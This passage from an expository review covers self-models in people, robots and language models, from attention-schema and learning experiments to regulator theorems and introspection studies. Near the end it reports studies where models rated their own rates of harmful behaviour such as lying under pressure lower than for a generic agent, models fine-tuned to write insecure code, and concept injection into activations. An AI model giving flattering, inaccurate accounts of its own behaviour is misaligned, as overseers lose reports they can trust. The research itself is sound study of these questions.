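A spot can flash too briefly for someone to notice and still speed up their response to whatever appears next in the same place. According to attention schema theory, people report being aware of something when it has their attention and their attention schema represents that attention. If the spot draws attention but the person reports seeing nothing, the schema has failed to represent that attention. Graziano and Webb compare this to reaching with an anesthetized arm, which is possible but clumsy. The theory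 therefore predicts that people can attend to a stimulus they don't notice but will control that attention poorly.

Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016), in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, tested this by flashing a white spot on one side of a screen for about 50 milliseconds. Rings then appeared on both sides. People reported seeing the spot on 30% of trials when the rings followed immediately and on 80% when they followed after a 50-millisecond gap. Next, people judged the tilt of a line on one side of the screen. The researchers measured how much attention the spot had drawn by comparing response times for lines on the spot's side and lines on the opposite side.

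In the first experiment, people had to report whether they had seen the spot, so they had a reason to attend to it. Their attention to a visible spot stayed about the same over the next 600 milliseconds, while their attention to a hidden spot rose and fell. In the second experiment, the spot was irrelevant. People who saw it shifted their attention away after about half a second, an automatic response called inhibition of return. When the spot was hidden, their attention just faded. In the third experiment, the contrast of a barely visible dot affected attention more when people were sure they hadn't seen it.

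The first two experiments each tested 75 people, split into five groups of 15, with a different delay for each group. The researchers therefore inferred the unstable attention in the first experiment from differences between groups, without observing it fluctuate in any one person. But each group was tested with both visible and hidden spots, so having unusual people in some groups can't easily explain why only attention to hidden spots varied. These results are evidence of better control of attention rather than faster learning, because the task gave people nothing to learn about where to attend.

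In *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness*, Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues (2020) added a pattern for people to learn. A ring appeared as a cue in one of ten places. Half a second later, a target appeared in the same place or one position to the left or right. For each person, one side was likelier, with the target appearing there on 70% of trials, so it helped to shift attention to that side of the cue. The table shows how much faster people responded at the cue's location than beside it, and on the likely side than on the unlikely one.

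| What people were aware of | People | Pull toward the cue | Shift toward the likely side |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue and the rule | 28 | 7.3 ms | 8.9 ms |
| The cue only | 25 | 13.8 ms | 10.4 ms |
| Neither | 27 | 7.4 ms | 3.8 ms (not significant) |
| Neither, last 100 of 600 trials | 36 | Not reported | 10.7 ms |

The first three experiments had 200 trials each. People who saw the cue learned to use the rule even when they couldn't say what it was, while people who didn't see it showed no clear sign of learning until the last 100 of 600 trials. Of the findings in these studies, this comes closest to evidence that an attention schema speeds up learning. Wilterson and colleagues suggest that people have a fast, model-based way of learning that requires awareness of the cue and a slow, model-free way that doesn't, but they say their results only hint at this.

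The shifts of 10.4 and 3.8 milliseconds in the table differ by 6.6, with a standard error of about 5.2, so chance could easily explain the gap (p ≈ 0.2). The longer experiment makes slow learning more plausible, since another 36 people showed no clear shift in their first 500 trials.

### A schema or a broadcast?

These experiments changed what people could see, and the researchers inferred what happened to the schema. That inference depends on the theory's most disputed claim, that awareness is a sign of the schema.

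Webb and colleagues argue against the alternative explanation that people simply decide how much attention to pay to things they can see. They say that inhibition of return isn't a decision, and that the effect of contrast appeared within 50 milliseconds, probably too soon for a decision.

Global workspace theory is a more serious rival. Its supporters, including the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, hold that the brain broadcasts conscious information widely, while unconscious information stays in specialized networks. *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks* (2021) describes the theory's direct link between consciousness and control, and the continuing debate about whether control requires awareness. On this view, people fail to use a hidden cue because the system that has to learn "attend to the right of the cue" never receives the cue's position. The agent without a schema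 in the catching game had a similar problem, because it lacked an easy way to locate its spotlight.

Hiding a stimulus may also weaken the brain's response to it. *Interocular suppression prevents interference in a flanker task* (2015) found that hidden distractors had no effect on performance, but notes that the method of hiding them may have degraded the signal. A weaker response is less likely to explain the results of the spot and ring experiments, where hidden stimuli still drew attention. At one delay, the hidden spot drew more attention than the visible one.

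A better test would keep the stimulus visible and mislead people about how much attention they were paying to it. If their control of attention got worse, that would support the attention schema explanation over the broadcast one.

The evidence from other research groups is mixed. Baier, Goller and Ansorge (2020) conclude in *Awareness and Stimulus-Driven Spatial Attention as Independent Processes* that the two are independent. This fits the finding that hidden stimuli attract attention, but not the finding that awareness changes the effect of contrast. *Neither exogenous, nor endogenous* (2025) reports an experiment with emotional faces in which whether people directed attention toward threat depended on their awareness of the link between cue and target, whereas Wilterson and colleagues' participants did not need that awareness.

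At most, these experiments imply that an artificial agent's controller should have information about what is currently drawing the agent's attention. Engineers can supply that information directly, as they did in the catching games, without building anything that resembles awareness.

### Correcting movements

A forward model predicts the sensory result of a motor command, such as where the hand will end up. It is a self-model of the body, like the ones Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained for their robots. The difference between the predicted and actual result is called a sensory prediction error. In the standard account, the brain uses this error to correct the forward model, then uses the corrected model to plan the next movement.

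Researchers often study this by having people steer a cursor with a hand they can't see. The computer rotates the cursor's path, for example by 45° counterclockwise, and people gradually learn to move clockwise to compensate. A simple description of the learning is

xₙ₊₁ = a xₙ + b(45 − xₙ),

where xₙ is the compensation in degrees on movement n, a is the share of it that the person retains, and b is the share of the remaining error that they correct. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, someone who starts with no compensation has 4.5° after one movement and about 29° after ten. When the rotation stops, they miss in the opposite direction, because the compensation is still there.

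Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006), in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, separated prediction error from failure at the task. They told people about a 45° rotation of the cursor and instructed them to aim at a neighboring target 45° clockwise. This worked immediately, but accuracy then got worse. Although the cursor was hitting the right target, it wasn't going where people aimed, so they kept adapting and overshot. They adapted at about the same rate as people without a strategy. The gap between the planned and actual movement drove their learning, even when correcting it made them worse at the task.

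In *An explicit strategy prevails when the cerebellum fails to compute movement errors*, Taylor, Klemfuss and Ivry (2010) gave a similar task to people with degeneration of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. These patients followed the strategy easily and drifted much less than healthy people. In ordinary rotation tasks, where adaptation is useful, people with cerebellar damage tend to adapt less. This is good evidence that the cerebellum helps people learn from movement errors, but it doesn't establish that they plan movements with a forward model.

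The brain could instead use the error to adjust its commands directly. Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021), in *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, compared these possibilities by reversing the cursor's movements as a mirror would. If the hand goes slightly too far right, the cursor goes too far left. Someone who corrects the command directly will then move the hand further right, which sends the cursor even further left. Someone who plans with a forward model should improve once the model has learned the reversal. In experiments with 47 people, unconscious adaptation made the errors larger, in a pattern that fitted direct correction. Hadjiosif and colleagues accept that people use forward models to keep track of the body, but doubt that this kind of learning relies on them for planning.

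Robots that adapt to damage directly also need to know which way to correct their commands. A forward model should help more when that direction changes, for instance if someone reverses the wiring of a motor. The human experiments also can't be compared directly with robots that learn from reward, because a person sees how far and in which direction the cursor missed, which is far more information than a reward of 0 for a miss.

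### Choosing what to study

A student revising vocabulary has to decide which words to study again. A judgment of learning, an estimate of how likely they are to remember an item later, could guide that decision. Artificial agents use competence models for the same purpose when they choose what to practice.

In *Evidence that judgments of learning are causally related to study choice*, Metcalfe and Finn (2008) tested whether people's study choices follow their actual learning or their judgments of it. They led people to misjudge what they knew by showing some word pairs three times in the first round and once in the second, and others once and then three times. People ended up knowing both sets equally well, but they expected to remember the first set better and more often chose to restudy the second. When people made their judgments after a delay, the bias disappeared from both their judgments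 and their choices. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (2026) notes that delayed judgments are generally more accurate.

This is strong evidence that choices don't simply follow actual learning, but weaker evidence that the judgments cause the choices. Remembering a poor first round could both lower someone's judgment and, separately, make them want to study more. People can also choose not to act on their judgments. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* (2026) gives the example of someone who rates 40 of 60 items as poorly learned but doesn't want to make the effort to restudy them all.

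*Study Efficacy and the Region of Proximal Learning Framework* (Kornell and Metcalfe, 2006) provides better evidence of a benefit. People learned more when they could control what they studied. When choosing among items they didn't know, they chose the easiest and benefited. The catching arm would make a similar choice if it practiced medium throws instead of fast ones. But these experiments tested the whole process of choosing, and people might choose well from simple cues about difficulty, without a detailed model of their own memory.

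Asking people to judge their own learning can interfere with it. In *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 33 students studied 64 unrelated word pairs and judged their learning of half of them. They chose to restudy 48% of the judged pairs and 40% of the others, but recalled 41% of the judged pairs and 45% of the others. Making judgments also didn't help them identify the pairs they would later forget. It increased restudy choices for related word pairs and general knowledge questions too.

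*Are restudy decisions reactively altered by judgments of learning?* (Ingendahl and Undorf, 2026) found no reliable change in restudy choices across two preregistered experiments with about 340 people. Recall of unrelated pairs fell again. The two papers' results may differ because Ingendahl and Undorf told people in advance that they wouldn't get to restudy anything, while Liu and colleagues told them only afterwards. Nobody in these experiments restudied, so neither paper shows whether making judgments would eventually have led to faster learning.

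*Learners' Ability to Decide What Not to Study* (2017) found that people chose what to restudy more accurately after trying to recall an answer and rating their confidence in it than after predicting whether they would remember it later. An actual attempt seems to provide better evidence than a forecast, which fits He and colleagues' finding that their planner's self-model worked better when it trained on real attempts.

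People's models of their own learning can also stay wrong. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) reviewed research on self-regulated learning and concluded that people often misunderstand how they learn and so manage their study badly. In four experiments, *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* (2026) found that feedback did not correct mistaken judgments of learning. Artificial agents have an advantage here because developers can record every attempt and train the competence model on the results.

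### Learning from confidence

People might also learn from their own confidence in place of feedback. In *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback* (Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues, 2016), 29 people judged which way a faint striped pattern was tilted. They rated their confidence on every trial but never found out whether they were right. During training, the contrast they needed to reach about 80% accuracy fell from 8.6% to 7.7%. Tests before and after training showed that they improved for the orientation they had practiced but not for another one, and the researchers could still detect this difference ten weeks later.

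The researchers modeled this learning with a connection between each orientation detector and each possible decision. The strength w of a connection changes by

Δw = α(c − c̄)EA,

where c is confidence on the current trial, c̄ is a running average of recent confidence, E is the detector's signal, A is the activity of the decision unit, and α is the learning rate. If someone is more confident than usual, the connections behind that answer get stronger. If they are less confident than usual, those connections get weaker. Confidence therefore takes the place of reward.

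Brain scans fitted this account. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that also responds to unexpected rewards, rose and fell with c − c̄. People whose left ventral striatum responded more strongly tended to improve more (correlation 0.40). The study had only 29 people, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.03 to 0.67. The correlation on the right side, 0.27, wasn't significant.

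Confidence has only been shown to correlate with learning, because no group had its confidence altered during training. *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals* (2024) notes that people can also improve through mere exposure to a stimulus and learn faster with explicit feedback. *The value of confidence* (2022) extends the idea to learning which options are valuable, again without outside feedback. Researchers could test whether confidence causes the improvement by raising or lowering it during training without changing accuracy. If it does, people whose confidence no longer tracks their accuracy should learn less.

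An artificial agent could use the same rule when nobody can check its answers. But the rule depends on confidence being a good guide to accuracy, as it was for the people in this experiment. A language model that makes the confident, consistent mistakes Yax and colleagues found would reinforce those mistakes.

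## Does theory say that a capable agent must model itself?

The experiments on robots, neural networks and people tested whether a self-model helps. Some theorists make the stronger claim that an agent can't perform well without a model. Most of their theorems concern models of the environment, so what they imply about self-models depends on how much of the agent counts as part of its environment.

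### What the good regulator theorem proves

A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. Conant and Ashby argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) that a good regulator must model the system it regulates, and concluded that a successful brain must learn by forming models of its environment. Graziano and Webb argue for an attention schema in the same way, treating attention as the system the brain must control.

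In Conant and Ashby's setup, the system is in some state, the regulator makes a response, and the two together determine an outcome z. Regulation succeeds if the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by the entropy

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

The entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose a heating controller faces cold days and mild days. High heat on a cold day and low heat on a mild day both bring the room to 20°C, while the other combinations leave it too cold or too warm. The controller reduces the entropy to zero by always choosing high heat on cold days and low heat on mild ones.

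The proof generalizes this example. If a regulator sometimes responded to the same state in two ways that led to different outcomes, it could reduce the entropy of the outcomes by using one response more often and the other less. An optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so it can keep just one response for each state without doing any worse. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its responses are a mapping of the system's states.

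This is a very weak sense of "model". The rule "high heat when it's cold, low heat when it's mild" can't predict how warm the room would get if the controller chose low heat on a cold day. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule may even be constant. If the room is so well insulated that low heat keeps it at 20°C in any weather, a controller that never changes its setting counts as a model of the room.

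The theorem also doesn't cover every good regulator, despite the paper's title. A controller that tossed a coin to choose between a gas heater and an equally effective electric one would work perfectly without following a fixed rule. Conant and Ashby accept that such regulators exist but call them unnecessarily complex. Entropy is an odd measure of success, too, since a room always at 5°C has zero entropy and would count as perfectly regulated.

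For attention, the theorem requires at most that the brain's responses depend on where attention currently is. In the catching game, the rule "move the spotlight toward the ball's column" would be enough. Attention schema theory claims much more, since its schema also makes predictions.

### When the model is trivial

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that covers all good regulators but uses a different definition of having a model. An observer first decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combinations that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret each agent state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set.

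For example, suppose a thermostat turns the heating off above 24°C and on below 20°C, and the temperature changes by at most one degree between readings. If the room starts in the right range, it stays between 19°C and 24°C while the heating is on, and between 20°C and 25°C while it is off. An observer can treat "on" and "off" as beliefs that the temperature lies in those ranges. Each new reading changes these beliefs consistently with the evidence, although the thermostat discards most of the detail. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it this way.

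The interpretation can be trivial. A doorstop does its job with only one state, so the observer can attribute to it only one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They also emphasize that the observer chooses the agent's boundary, its goal and the interpretation. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a researcher could find a model inside the agent and remove it.

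An animal that keeps its own temperature steady is regulating itself, but the beliefs it has under the theorem are still about its environment. An observer could get a model of attention only by treating the part of the brain that controls attention as the whole agent and attention as part of its environment, and that model could still be as trivial as the doorstop's.

### What a general agent has to know

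Richens and colleagues proved a more informative result, because their models have to predict what each action will do. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. They also assume that the agent always sees the current state and has at least two possible actions, and that the probabilities of those actions' effects never change.

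The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best possible chance is 80%, the agent's chance must be at least 72%.

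Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate P̂, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If δ is 0.1 and P is 0.5, the estimate is within 0.075 of the true value at a depth of 101 and within 0.024 at a depth of 1,001. But if P is 0.001, the error at a depth of 101 can be almost five times as large as P, so a capable agent may still know little about rare events.

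The estimate comes from giving the agent a series of bets. Suppose a command moves a robot's elbow one notch with probability 0.7. In each bet, the agent has to return to the same starting position and try the command ten times. Before the tries begin, its first action commits it to one of two goals, either at most r successes or more than r successes. The chance of more than six successes is 65%, and the chance of more than seven is 38%. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than" up to r = 6 and "at most" from r = 7. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7. A slightly imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which is why the error depends on δ.

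Since the proof doesn't depend on how the agent learned, Richens and colleagues conclude that no model-free method can produce a general agent without a world model. They also show that the result holds only for agents that pursue goals with more than one step. An agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state even if its choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

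In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues still recovered fairly accurate models of the environment, and the average error shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent is good at only some goals, its behavior can fit an incorrect model as well as the true one.

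"Containing a world model" here means only that the information is recoverable from the agent's choices. The robot could have memorized 11 answers, one for each value of r from 0 to 10, and those answers would reveal the probability of 0.7 just as well. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses a model to plan.

However, memorizing answers soon becomes impractical. An environment with 20 states and five actions has up to 2,000 transition probabilities, and ten-trial bets on all of them would require 22,000 answers. These bets are only one type of goal, and Cifuentes (2026) notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A shared model is a far more compact way to be good at many goals, so a general agent could plausibly learn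 one, though the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

### Is the agent part of its own world model?

If the environment's state includes the angles of a robot's joints, a general agent has to know how those joints respond to commands. The theorem therefore covers the kind of body model that Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained. But the theorem gives no reason for the agent to store knowledge of its body separately from knowledge of the floor.

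The theorem doesn't cover the agent's own computation, such as its memory, confidence and attention weights, because these aren't part of the environment's state. A world model also predicts what would follow from an action, not which action the agent will choose. The environment would include a robot's camera or the movable spotlight in the catching game, but not the attention inside a transformer, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a transformer to develop an attention schema.

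Later work removes some of the assumptions but keeps this division. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state, provided that δ is below one-half. This seems to imply that an agent can know its world without observing anything, because the goals are still defined by the true state and the agent has to know which outcomes are likely even if it never sees them. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it doesn't need to know the underlying world.

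Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks what an agent's memory must contain, assuming only that the agent does well on average. Suppose a robot arm sees the same camera image on two occasions, but its motor is cool the first time and overheated the second. A fixed series of commands gets the hand to a ball 80% of the time with a cool motor and 20% of the time with a hot one. The arm has to bet on whether the hand will reach the ball. If its memory is identical on both occasions, it has to bet in the same way on both. Whichever outcome it bets on, its chance of winning on one occasion is 20% when it could have been 80%, a shortfall of 75%. There is no shortfall on the other occasion, so the average is 37.5%, and betting at random doesn't reduce it. An arm with a smaller average shortfall must remember something that distinguishes a hot motor from a cool one.

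That memory would be a simple self-model, and an emergent one if nobody had trained the arm to report its temperature. But the bets specify the commands in advance, so the arm never has to predict its own decisions. Nayebi also stresses that good performance requires only the distinctions that the tasks test. If the motor never overheats, the arm doesn't need to represent the motor's temperature. Nayebi also shows that when tasks fall into separate groups, the memory must preserve the distinctions that each group tests. This constrains what the memory contains, but information about the motor could still be spread throughout the network.

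These arguments plausibly extend to competence. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can meet its goal by either repairing a machine or finding an engineer. Suppose a perfect robot would complete the repair 90% of the time, but this robot is clumsy and would complete it only 30% of the time. It has a 60% chance of finding an engineer. If it chooses according to what a perfect robot could do, it will attempt the repair and achieve a third of the best possible success rate. If it chooses according to its own ability, it will look for an engineer and achieve two-thirds of that rate.

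If the robot only had to deal with one machine, it could learn the rule "find an engineer". If it faced thousands of different faults and could repair some of them, it would need information that predicts its own success. The planner built by He and colleagues faced a similar problem when it chose subgoals, and it did much better with a model of what it could reach. These examples suggest, but don't prove, that agents with uneven abilities will need to represent their competence if they often have to choose between doing a task and getting help.

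Interacting with other agents could give an agent another reason to predict itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealized agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can use its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two identical copies each earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5. An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent of its own will defect, because defecting earns more whatever the copy does. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice will cooperate, and both will earn 3 points instead of 1.

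Meulemans and colleagues build self-prediction into their agents, so their results show what it can achieve but not that capable agents must have it. They note that agents based on foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current chatbots, also predict actions and observations together. Such training could produce some self-prediction without anyone adding a separate self-model.

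### Why a self-model has to leave things out

An agent that is part of the world can't represent the whole world in perfect detail, because it would have to represent itself in perfect detail too. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that this self-model would be as big as the agent, leaving no room for anything else. The paper argues that agents need high-level models, which describe tables and chairs instead of atoms. A robot's self-model would similarly describe its elbow or its chance of success instead of every weight in its network.

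Self-reference can also make an accurate self-model impossible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of an unfinished road while the builders, who can see the map, deliberately build the road differently, so no map can be accurate. Similarly, no self-model can correctly predict an agent that reads the prediction and then does the opposite, however much memory the agent has.

The limit on size doesn't prevent a program from having access to its own complete code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene to construct a program with this access. A program can't contain a literal copy of itself, because a part is always shorter than the whole, but it can contain a description of the rest of the program and instructions for reconstructing that description. If the rest of the program can't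 be compressed, the description will take up at least half of the total space, which is an inefficient use of an agent's memory.

A program can know its own code without knowing everything it will do. A program that tried to simulate its entire run would have to simulate itself running the simulation, and so on without end. Zhang and colleagues therefore have their program simulate itself for only a limited number of steps. They also prove that no procedure can determine in every case whether a modified program would perform better than the original.

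Zhang and colleagues prove that an agent must have a complete description of itself if it can work out and make any specified change to any part of its code without outside help. This comes closer than the world-model theorems to showing that an agent needs a self-model. But few tasks require an agent to rewrite every part of itself, and an agent whose developers give it a copy of its code doesn't need to store a description. The description also doesn't have to predict anything. For example, a program that prints its own code has a complete description of itself but can't estimate its chance of catching a ball.

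These limits are consistent with Graziano's view that the attention schema is a rough sketch. They explain why a self-model would be simplified, but not why an agent would have one at all.

### Would training produce a self-model anyway?

Even if a capable agent doesn't strictly need a self-model, training might produce one. The argument is that self-models make learning faster, and training favors whatever does that.

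The first premise holds at most for some self-models and some tasks. Self-prediction helped He and colleagues' planner but not Xie's agent. In most of the experiments that found a gain, an equally good model of something else might have helped as much.

The second premise rests on a confusion between selecting whole training runs and selecting individual updates. Suppose an agent needs 10,000 updates to learn a task, but only 6,000 if it uses the first 1,000 to build a self-model. A developer who compared the two runs would choose the one with the self-model. But gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, doesn't compare runs. At each update it changes the weights in the direction that reduces the current error. It will build the self-model only if the early, incomplete versions already reduce the error, or if the self-model develops as a side effect of something else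 that does.

If adding a self-model improves an agent, the agent's ordinary training can't already have produced one that was just as useful. SPR clearly outscored a matched Rainbow agent that could, in principle, have learned to predict its own future codes without being explicitly trained to. Wilterson and Graziano's agent without a schema could also have learned where its spotlight was, yet it tracked the ball badly. Evidence that designers should add self-models is therefore also evidence against self-models arising on their own, at least in networks of that size with that much training.

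If a larger network gains nothing from an added self-model, it may already have an implicit one, or it may not need one. To find out which, researchers would have to look inside the network for information about the agent itself and edit any they find.

More data can also make a self-model unnecessary. A robot arm that practices every type of throw thousands of times can learn which commands work without a separate model of its elbow. When data is easy to collect, there is also less benefit in using a self-model to reduce how much the arm needs.

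A better argument for emergence relies on performance instead of speed. If an agent needs certain information about itself to do its tasks well, and training makes it do them well, then the trained agent must have that information. Nayebi's theorem supports this argument for facts such as a motor's temperature. The theorem applies to any training method, but it doesn't show that training will succeed or that the information will make learning faster. It also allows for an implicit self-model that would be hard to separate from the rest of the network.

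The case for efficiency is strongest when training directly rewards fast learning. Suppose a network with a memory plays thousands of short games in which it controls one of four identical figures, as in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, and the figure changes every game. Each move it wastes before finding its figure lowers its reward. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents in a similar position, which must work out from their own experience what kind of environment they are in and hold any knowledge of it in memory. In the four-figure game, the network's memory would have to record which figures had moved as commanded, because no fixed rule could identify the right one in advance.

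If this network learned to play well, it would have an emergent model of its location in the scene. Researchers could test whether it used that model by editing its memory halfway through a game so that it identified a different figure as its own. If it did use the model, the network should then steer its real figure as if that figure were standing where the other one is, until its mistakes revealed the error.

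## Do language models develop self-models without being trained to?

If a user asks a chatbot whether it would abandon a correct answer under pressure, it will usually give a fluent reply. The reply might repeat general claims about AI assistants from the chatbot's training text. It might be an inference from the chatbot's earlier answers, which anyone reading the conversation could also make. Or it might depend on internal states that a reader can't see, in which case researchers say the model has privileged access to itself. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues count this as introspection only if the model's way of finding out about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outside observer could use with the same amount of computation or less.

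### Can a model predict its own behavior?

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues compared a model's predictions of its own behavior with those of a second model trained on records of that behavior. The first model predicted itself more accurately, which suggests that it had privileged access to information about itself that was not in the records. The models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of this self-knowledge, so it was trained rather than emergent.

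*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models with different training data might differ in ways unrelated to introspection. According to Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau's *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), when that paper tested judgments about language, the advantage of self-reports came largely from similarity between models. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that a model could predict itself by simulating its own answer. For example, a model can predict the first letter of its answer to a riddle by working out the answer and checking how it starts. An outside observer would need a copy of the model to do this, but the model itself needs no stored self-knowledge.

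More recent tests give weaker evidence of self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models (counting the same model with and without reasoning as two) behaved in nine evaluations of traits such as sycophancy and lying under pressure. Each model then predicted how often it would show the behavior in different situations. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means the predictions were useless and 1 means a perfect match.

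| Information available | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behavior no better than its answers about AI agents in general. The average measured behavior of the other models predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.53, even though the models did not all behave alike. The share of reliable variation specific to one model ranged from about 4% on tests of capability to about 97% on tests of whether agents follow policies. Models consistently gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves, putting their own rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic agent.

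*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) asked 18 models more specific questions, such as whether a change to the prompt would change their answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a math problem. After the researchers inserted a misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Both models could compare the two prompts, and both predicted that their answer would stay the same.

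Zeng and colleagues compared each model's predictions about itself with a simple rule based on its usual behavior. If a model changes its answer only 5% of the time, a rule that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time, so a score of 95% would show no self-knowledge. By this standard, current models can predict themselves somewhat, but far from perfectly.

### Describing habits learned in training

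Another approach is to train a new habit into a model and then ask the model about it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky decisions or write insecure code. The models could then describe these habits, for example by stating that the code they write is insecure. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) counts this among the abilities that emerge without explicit training, since the models were trained on the habits but not on describing them.

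When a model accurately describes an arbitrary habit of its own, general knowledge about AI assistants is an unlikely explanation. Singh and colleagues recount that Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices by giving randomly generated weights to different features, and that the models could report those weights accurately. But the models may have been using stored knowledge about the habit rather than observing the decision as it happened.

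*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) suggests how a model could gain knowledge about itself without being trained to. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to produce particular words, drawn at random from a list of 50, as the first or second word of its reply. The model then became better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which it had never seen in training. Apparently, it had learned to associate each prompt with a word, and a question about the prompt brought up the same word. This association gives the model correct information about itself without it having to inspect its internal state.

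### Planting a concept in the activations

Researchers can test privileged access more directly by changing a model's activations but not its text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this with patterns that represent concepts. To get the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was about to discuss bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, then added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

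At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept on about 20% of trials. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. Injecting the same patterns didn't make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

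In another experiment, Lindsey forced Claude to reply with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word. Injecting the pattern after the reply didn't have a similar effect. Claude evidently uses information about itself, in this case its earlier activations, to judge whether it meant to say a word.

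Lederman and Mahowald repeated the first experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. They counted only coherent replies and averaged over several injection strengths. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection on 54% of trials and Llama 3.1 405B on 32%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying it.

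Some of the reports weren't specific to introspection. At one of the layers where detection worked well, injections also led Qwen to report on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree on 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported injections into itself, so Lederman and Mahowald think part of the effect is real.

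Singh and colleagues asked whether models can distinguish a change to their activations from a strange prompt. In some trials, they injected nothing but told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had passed a version of Lindsey's test, but both also reported injected thoughts in these trials. When the possible answers included a change to the prompt, Llama did about as well as chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

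Passing the injection trials still requires some privileged access, because nothing in the text reveals the injection. Singh and colleagues object to the stronger conclusion that the model represents its own states. They point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded a certain size. The program would often be right, but it would have at most a very simple self-model.

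They also found that some earlier evidence for introspection doesn't require privileged access. In those experiments, language models learned from examples to predict labels based on their own hidden activations. A simple classifier that received only the input words predicted the labels as well or better.

### Did the ability emerge?

Lindsey says in Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* that the ability to notice injections "emerged without training". It does seem to be emergent, but it depends on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of Gemma 3 27B.

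| Version of the model | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there isn't one |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to predict text | About 40% | 42.3% |
| After further training as an assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant with its tendency to refuse requests removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

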